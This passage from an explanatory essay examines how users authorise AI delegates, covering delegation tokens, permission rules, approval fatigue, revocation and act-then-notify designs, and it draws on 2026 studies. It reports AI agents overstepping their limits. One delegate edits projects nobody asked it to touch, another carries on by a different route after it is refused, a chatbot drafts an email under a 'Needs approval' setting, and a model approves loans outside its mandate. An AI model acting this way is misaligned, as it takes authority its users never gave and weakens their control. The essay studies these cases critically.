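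South and colleagues focus on showing who is acting for whom. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use for logins and app permissions. One token identifies the user, another identifies the AI delegate, and the user signs a third that authorises the delegate to act for her. This third token can record what the delegate may do, when the permission expires and where a website can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

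Such a token would show the airline Ana's spending limit, as would a limit set on the airline's own permission page. If the token allowed more than she had privately told the assistant to spend, the airline would have a stronger case against her.

In Thareja, Rynge and colleagues' *Pegasus AI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, every job an AI delegate submits carries the user's own identity. That identity shows whose account is responsible for the job, but not whether the user asked for it.

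Ana would probably rather write her limits in plain language than in code, but a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate her words into precise rules, which she then reviews and corrects. If she skips the review, the record she signs contains the model's unchecked interpretation of her wishes.

A secure record can also preserve a wrong description. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that logs evidence before an action takes effect and ties each approval to the proposal the approver saw. In one test, a model approved six loans outside its mandate, and the system's automatic check blocked them all. In two further tests, where a stand-in for the model approved everything, the system blocked all 41 loans declared above the limit but paid seven whose declarations understated the request. If Ana's assistant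 misread the airline's page and asked her to approve a "refundable" ticket, the log would prove what it had told her. That would help her claim against the provider, but it wouldn't stop the purchase.

### What a 400-euro rule leaves open

Suppose Ana has set the rule "Purchases under 400 euros: do it automatically." The assistant finds the Lisbon conference in her calendar and buys the 340-euro ticket. A program that checks purchases against the rule would allow the ticket, but it would also allow a 390-euro coffee machine, and the rule doesn't show that she wanted either.

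A reasonable person would probably understand the rule as removing the confirmation step for things she has asked for. On that reading, the assistant still has no authority in version (d), where she said nothing about a flight, and "Find me a flight" in version (a) is still a request for a search. In version (b), the rule lets the assistant pay without checking with her, but it doesn't make 340 euros a reasonable price. In version (c), her specific limit of 300 euros should override the general one.

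South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as accounts and files, from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources, whereas tasks are often too open-ended to define precisely. Ana's 400-euro rule is easy to enforce because it limits only spending. "Book flights to conferences I've registered for, under 400 euros" describes what she wants much more fully, but to enforce it the software has to identify which conferences count.

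Software practitioners make a similar distinction. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had given a delegate access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The delegate had permission to edit those files, but the interviewee hadn't asked it to. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts and online communities, so this percentage may not hold for practitioners generally.

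### An experiment with users' own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether people could use standing rules to control an assistant. The analysis covered 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated day of emails, travel arrangements and other errands, in which the assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

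There were three conditions:

- 34 participants approved or denied every action.
- 44 used automated review, in which a model had allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.
- 35 set their own rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Before the simulation, everyone answered eight questions about whether an assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do something:

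| Category | As part of a request | Beyond the request |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Pay a necessary fee of under $40 | Buy an optional add-on or pass |
| Sending or publishing | Message a person the user has named | Post a public update about the user |
| Deleting | Delete obvious junk or a duplicate while tidying up | Permanently delete an old record |
| Private information | No question | Look through financial accounts to help with a budget; read private messages to fill in details |

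The answers didn't set anyone's rules. Yan used them to compare what participants said they wanted with what they later allowed.

| Condition | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 |
| Participants' own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 |

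After adjustment, participants who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who approved everything. They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than those with automated review, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they didn't reliably save time in a single day once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The saving might grow over a longer period because people would set the rules only once.

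The protection was weaker mainly because participants rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

When asked, participants in the rules group approved 66.8% of unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to review every action. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the assistant didn't ask participants in the rules group about categories they had set to "never" or "do it automatically". The experiment can't show why their approval rate was higher.

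Yan counts anything beyond the original task as overreach, even if the participant approved it. Under agency law, an approval would ordinarily give the assistant authority, and someone offered a lounge pass may simply decide it's worth $25. But in 56 cases, the assistant asked about an unrequested action of a kind the participant had said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or clicked without thinking much.

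In the simulated day, setting access to private information to "Never" would have blocked all unrequested access without stopping any necessary action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that setting, though they didn't know what the day would involve. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a provider can't treat that feeling as evidence that its permission settings protect users.

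Yan didn't assign everyone to the conditions at random, because some participants joined the rules group later to make it larger. Among the 94 who took part before that, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than the group that approved everything. It matters more that no real money or data was at stake, and that four broad categories may have been too coarse for people to choose anything except "ask me first".

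That choice would protect Ana's legal position, because the assistant couldn't buy on a prediction alone. But she would still have to decide well each time she was asked. Yan suggests that the assistant could notice a pattern in her decisions and propose a narrower rule for her to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

### Permissions granted to stop the questions

People may also grant too much because they are tired of deciding. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, warn that constant prompts can lead people to ignore warnings or grant more access than they should. They examined five commercial products in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings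 for that browser.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of practitioners said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and sometimes switched the permission checks off. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

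Suppose Ana is ordering groceries through her AI assistant and presses "always allow purchases" after the fifteenth prompt. She has given it a real permission, but a reasonable human assistant watching her would understand that she wanted to finish the groceries. The click would be weak evidence that she wants the assistant to buy a plane ticket a month later. A provider could avoid the problem by offering "allow for this order" as well as "always allow".

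A refusal can be just as unclear. One practitioner refused several of a delegate's requests, and the delegate then stopped asking and carried on in another way. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach. If Ana declines the 340-euro ticket, she may dislike the price or not want to go to Lisbon, so the assistant shouldn't respond by buying a 330-euro ticket from another airline.

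### Old permissions and withdrawn ones

Suppose Ana lets the assistant book flights to her work conferences in March, for up to 400 euros each. She changes jobs in June but leaves the conferences in her calendar. The software still treats her permission as valid, although the job change should end the assistant's authority to book these flights, just as a cancelled conference would. An expiry date would help, particularly if the permission ended after each trip.

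Withdrawing a permission can be difficult. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Michael and Roesner also couldn't revoke access to a folder from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant. A new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session still had them when reopened.

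Overlapping permissions create another problem, as *AC4A* (2026) explains. If Ana gives the assistant access to her calendar for October and later for the whole year, removing the October permission doesn't stop the assistant from reading October, because the year-long permission still covers it.

People may also share a delegate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps access to a shared delegate open as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. If Ana and her partner had both authorised a household assistant, it could keep working after she withdrew her authorisation. That is sensible for their shared shopping list, but the assistant shouldn't be able to keep using her card.

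If Ana withdraws a delegation token, the airline can easily find out at the address for checking withdrawals. If it doesn't check, it would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the assistant still had her permission.

Even a current rule may not work as the user expects. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They couldn't turn this behaviour off without removing access to the tool. An email draft is harmless, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. But if this one was right, the chatbot acted on inferred permission under a setting that appeared to require it to ask. Anthropic may have since changed this.

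### Acting first and telling the user afterwards

Instead of asking, an assistant could act, tell its user and give her time to undo the result. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a variation: the assistant announces what it will do and starts a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The experiment didn't test this.

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, studied how people react when an assistant acts first. They asked 30 students and professionals to imagine being the user in several scenarios. In one, a user taking a language class tells the assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user. The time is free and the details are correct.

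Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale as they read week-long histories of this kind. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant stopped following the user's preference and rose by an average of 1.27 points when an assistant resumed following it. These averages include both assistants that asked unnecessarily and assistants that acted without permission.

Another test weighed each mistake against less complete work. When the user required approval, participants chose an assistant that asked first over one that acted without asking in 68.3% of comparisons, even though the assistant that asked did less complete work. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead, participants chose an assistant that did so over one that asked unnecessarily in only 15.0% of comparisons if the assistant that went ahead did less complete work. Participants therefore tolerated an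 unnecessary question much more than an unauthorised action. The sample was small, and Oh and colleagues told participants which preferences to imagine.

These results suggest that prompt notice doesn't make up for ignoring a request to ask, even for something as easy to delete as a calendar entry. Notice is more suitable when Ana has agreed to it, for example by saying, "Book refundable conference flights and tell me. I'll cancel within a day if I don't want them." That instruction would give the assistant its authority. Without it, a notice can limit her loss but doesn't authorize the booking, and her silence would matter only under the rules on ratification.

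If the assistant sends a notice instead of a question, the purchase also stands when Ana is too busy to respond, whereas an unanswered question means it buys nothing. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, and she reads seven out of ten notices in time to cancel. If the assistant estimates a 92% chance that she wants a 340-euro ticket, the average loss from unwanted tickets falls from 27.20 euros per purchase without notice to 8.16 with it. She still pays for three in ten of the tickets she didn't want.

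Notice works well for moving a file to a folder or drafting a document, because Ana can undo these without losing anything. It works for deleting a file only if the file stays recoverable until she has had a fair chance to look. It fails for buying a non-refundable ticket, and for sending an email or publishing a post that people may read before she withdraws it. It also fails for reading her private messages or giving a website her passport number, because she cannot undo either disclosure.

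A settlement is also unsuitable, because the other side doesn't have to reopen the claim when Ana objects. Her failure to press "undo" isn't enough where the law requires express authority or an affirmative act of consent, as with gifts under the American power-of-attorney rules or consent to the use of personal data under the GDPR.
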